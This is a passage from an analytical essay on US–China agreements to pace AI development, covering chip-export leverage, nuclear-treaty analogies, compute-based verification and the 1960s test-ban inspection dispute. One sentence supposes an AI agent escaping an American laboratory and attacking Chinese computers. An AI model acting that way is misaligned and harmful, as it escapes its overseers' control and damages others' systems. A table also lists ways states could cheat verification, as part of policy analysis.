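If both countries went at half speed, China would take twelve months instead of six to cover the same gap, so the arrangement is less fair than it sounds. A ceiling lets China catch up, so China should prefer it. An American government that wanted to keep its lead should prefer the equal slowdown, so both governments could sincerely support pacing and still disagree about which kind.

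Countries have accepted second place before. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan agreed to have three tons of battleships for every five that the United States and Britain each had. In return, the two countries promised not to build new fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. An unequal agreement can last for some years if the weaker side gets something it values, but that side has a reason to leave when it grows stronger.

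### Threats, benefits or waiting

Goldstein and Salib want the United States to threaten to throttle China's AI development, most obviously by restricting chips, unless China agrees to mutual pacing. The threat works by making the alternative to a deal worse. For example, if China values second place at 4 and an unrestricted race at 5, it will refuse a deal that leaves it second. If losing access to chips would reduce the value of racing to 3, it should accept.

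But China must also believe that the pressure will ease once it agrees, and that is harder to believe after the American withdrawal from the Iran agreement. The United States has already imposed many of the restrictions it might threaten. The access to American chips that it can offer in return may be losing value too. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they were allowed to buy (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). As Huawei makes more chips, the threat of restrictions will weaken further, so an American government that wants to bargain with chips has a reason to do so soon.

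In *Chips for Peace* (2024), a title that recalls Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace, the AI policy lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier models, share the benefits of safe AI with other countries, and act together to stop outsiders from undercutting these rules. This gives countries that cannot build frontier models a good reason to join, but it offers China much less, because China can already build models only months behind the best.

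Sharing is also risky because a country could put peaceful help to another use, as India did with its research reactor. It could, for example, train a dangerous model on chips supplied for hospitals. If the country instead received access to a model running in American data centres, the United States could cut it off for breaking the rules. But the United States could also do so in an unrelated trade dispute, and China wants its own chips to avoid that kind of dependence.

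Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, among others, think the Nonproliferation Treaty became possible because the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other. In 1946 the United States could hope for a long monopoly and the Soviet Union wanted to catch up. By 1968 each could destroy the other, and both wanted to keep the bomb from other countries. If AI follows the same course, a serious agreement may have to wait until neither side expects to win.

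Waiting could be very dangerous, since the event that frightens both governments into acting might be the disaster they should have prevented. But both countries are already vulnerable to some of the same dangers. An AI agent that escapes from an American laboratory could attack Chinese computers, and a terrorist could use either country's model, whichever country is ahead. The two governments should therefore find it easier to agree on these dangers than on military superiority. The Nonproliferation Treaty dealt mainly with other countries, and the superpowers added thousands of warheads after they signed it. A similar agreement on AI would most likely aim to keep dangerous capabilities from criminals and smaller states while the United States and China continue to compete.

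### What inspectors could count

Rivals that agreed to slow down would need ways to check compliance, because trust alone would not be enough. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) lists ten, including satellite images, energy monitoring, whistleblowers and inspections of chip factories. All of them are better suited to checking equipment than ideas.

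| What to count | How to check it | How a state might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory records, serial numbers, visits | Smuggle chips or make them in secret |
| Data centres | Satellite images, visits | Use many small sites or underground ones |
| Power | Meters, images of heat and cooling equipment | Claim that it is for ordinary computing |
| Training runs | Records of what the chips did | Falsify records or use undeclared chips |

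A data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses about 140 megawatts, including cooling, which would be hard to hide. Inspectors who knew the number of chips could also work out the most it could have done:

calculations = chips × speed of each chip × share of its speed in use × time

An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. At 40 per cent of full speed, a data centre with 100,000 of them would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ calculations in 90 days. If a treaty banned training runs above 10²⁶ calculations, this data centre could break the limit in a month, so inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing.

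Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a record of the weights it was working on. The developer would also keep records of its training, and inspectors could repeat small parts of it to see whether the two matched. They would not need to check every chip. If a developer used one chip in a hundred for secret training and each of those held an incriminating record, a random sample of 300 chips would find at least one with a probability of

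1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

The method fails if the secret chips are at a site inspectors do not know about. It therefore depends on a reliable count of all the chips factories have made, including those made before the agreement.

Counting calculations also becomes less useful as methods improve. Researchers working with Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for language models to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could do with 10²⁶ calculations what had required 8 × 10²⁶ two years earlier. A fixed limit would gradually permit the models it was meant to prevent, so negotiators would have to keep lowering it.

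Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether computers are training a model or running it for users. In some of the most productive training, a model tries problems repeatedly and learns from its successes, which requires much the same computing as answering customers. Evaluators working inside the companies could tell the difference, because they could read internal plans and talk to engineers. But the American government would be very unlikely to let Chinese evaluators into Anthropic, where they could learn its training methods, and the Chinese government would object to American evaluators at DeepSeek for the same reason. Each country could use its own evaluators and share only their findings, but then each would have to trust the other's reports.

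### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem when they negotiated a ban on nuclear tests. Unlike an explosion in the air, an underground test could look like a small earthquake on a seismograph. The United States wanted to send teams to suspicious sites in the Soviet Union, but Soviet leaders saw such visits as an opportunity to spy.

In 1960 the Americans asked for about 20 inspections a year. They lowered the number as research showed that fewer Soviet earthquakes resembled explosions than they had thought. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three inspections, along with three automatic seismic stations on Soviet territory. He believed an American negotiator had told a Soviet official that this would be enough, but the Americans denied it. Early in 1963 the Americans lowered their request to seven. That April, Khrushchev complained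 to Norman Cousins, a visiting American editor, that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three inspections and the Americans had then asked for more.

A simple calculation suggests how much the difference mattered. Suppose seismographs record 50 suspicious tremors in a year, 5 of them secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test site. If better instruments rule out 35 of the earthquakes, only 15 suspicious tremors remain, including the 5 tests.

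| Suspicious tremors | Chance that 3 inspections find a test | Chance that 7 inspections find a test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28% | 55% |
| 15 | 74% | 98% |

Seven inspections are much better than three with the same instruments, but better instruments would more than make up for the difference. Neither government could treat the number as a technical matter, though. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and senators would have regarded each reduction as a concession. Khrushchev had already used political capital to offer three. The two sides also argued over whether to settle the number before or after the rules for the visits, such as how large an area a team could search.

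They never resolved the dispute. In July 1963 negotiators in Moscow agreed within two weeks to ban nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground. The treaty needed no inspectors. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but both superpowers conducted more tests after it than before.

An AI agreement could start in the same way, with a limit on the largest data centres or training runs, which are the easiest to see from outside. Progress might slow very little, though, because developers could turn to better methods and smaller runs, much as weapons designers moved their tests underground. The limit would still be useful if the largest runs were the most dangerous, or if it gave both governments practice in checking each other. If each side also declared its data centres and explained its largest runs, inspectors could save their few visits for unexplained activity.

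### Treaties or American power

Sceptics argue that the United States should rely on its power instead of a treaty. American threats stopped South Korea and Taiwan from building nuclear weapons, while North Korea built a bomb after joining the Nonproliferation Treaty. The sceptics expect American control over chips to do more to limit dangerous AI than an agreement that China may break. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution also thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

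The sceptics are right that much of the restraint came from pressure, but treaties helped to direct that pressure. Inspections gave governments evidence of cheating, and an agreed rule made it easier for other countries to join sanctions. The Soviet Union also restrained its allies, which American power alone could not have done.

The more serious problem is that the United States never had this kind of power over the Soviet Union and does not have it over China. South Korea depended on American troops for its survival, while China does not and has its own nuclear weapons. The United States can slow Chinese developers by withholding chips, but it cannot make them stop.

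The superpowers eventually limited their own weapons by treaty. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, they destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside a missile factory in the other's country. American power contributed, because the United States had put new missiles in Europe and could offer to remove them. But the Soviet Union had refused this kind of inspection for forty years, and accepted it only after Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to end the arms race, came to power.
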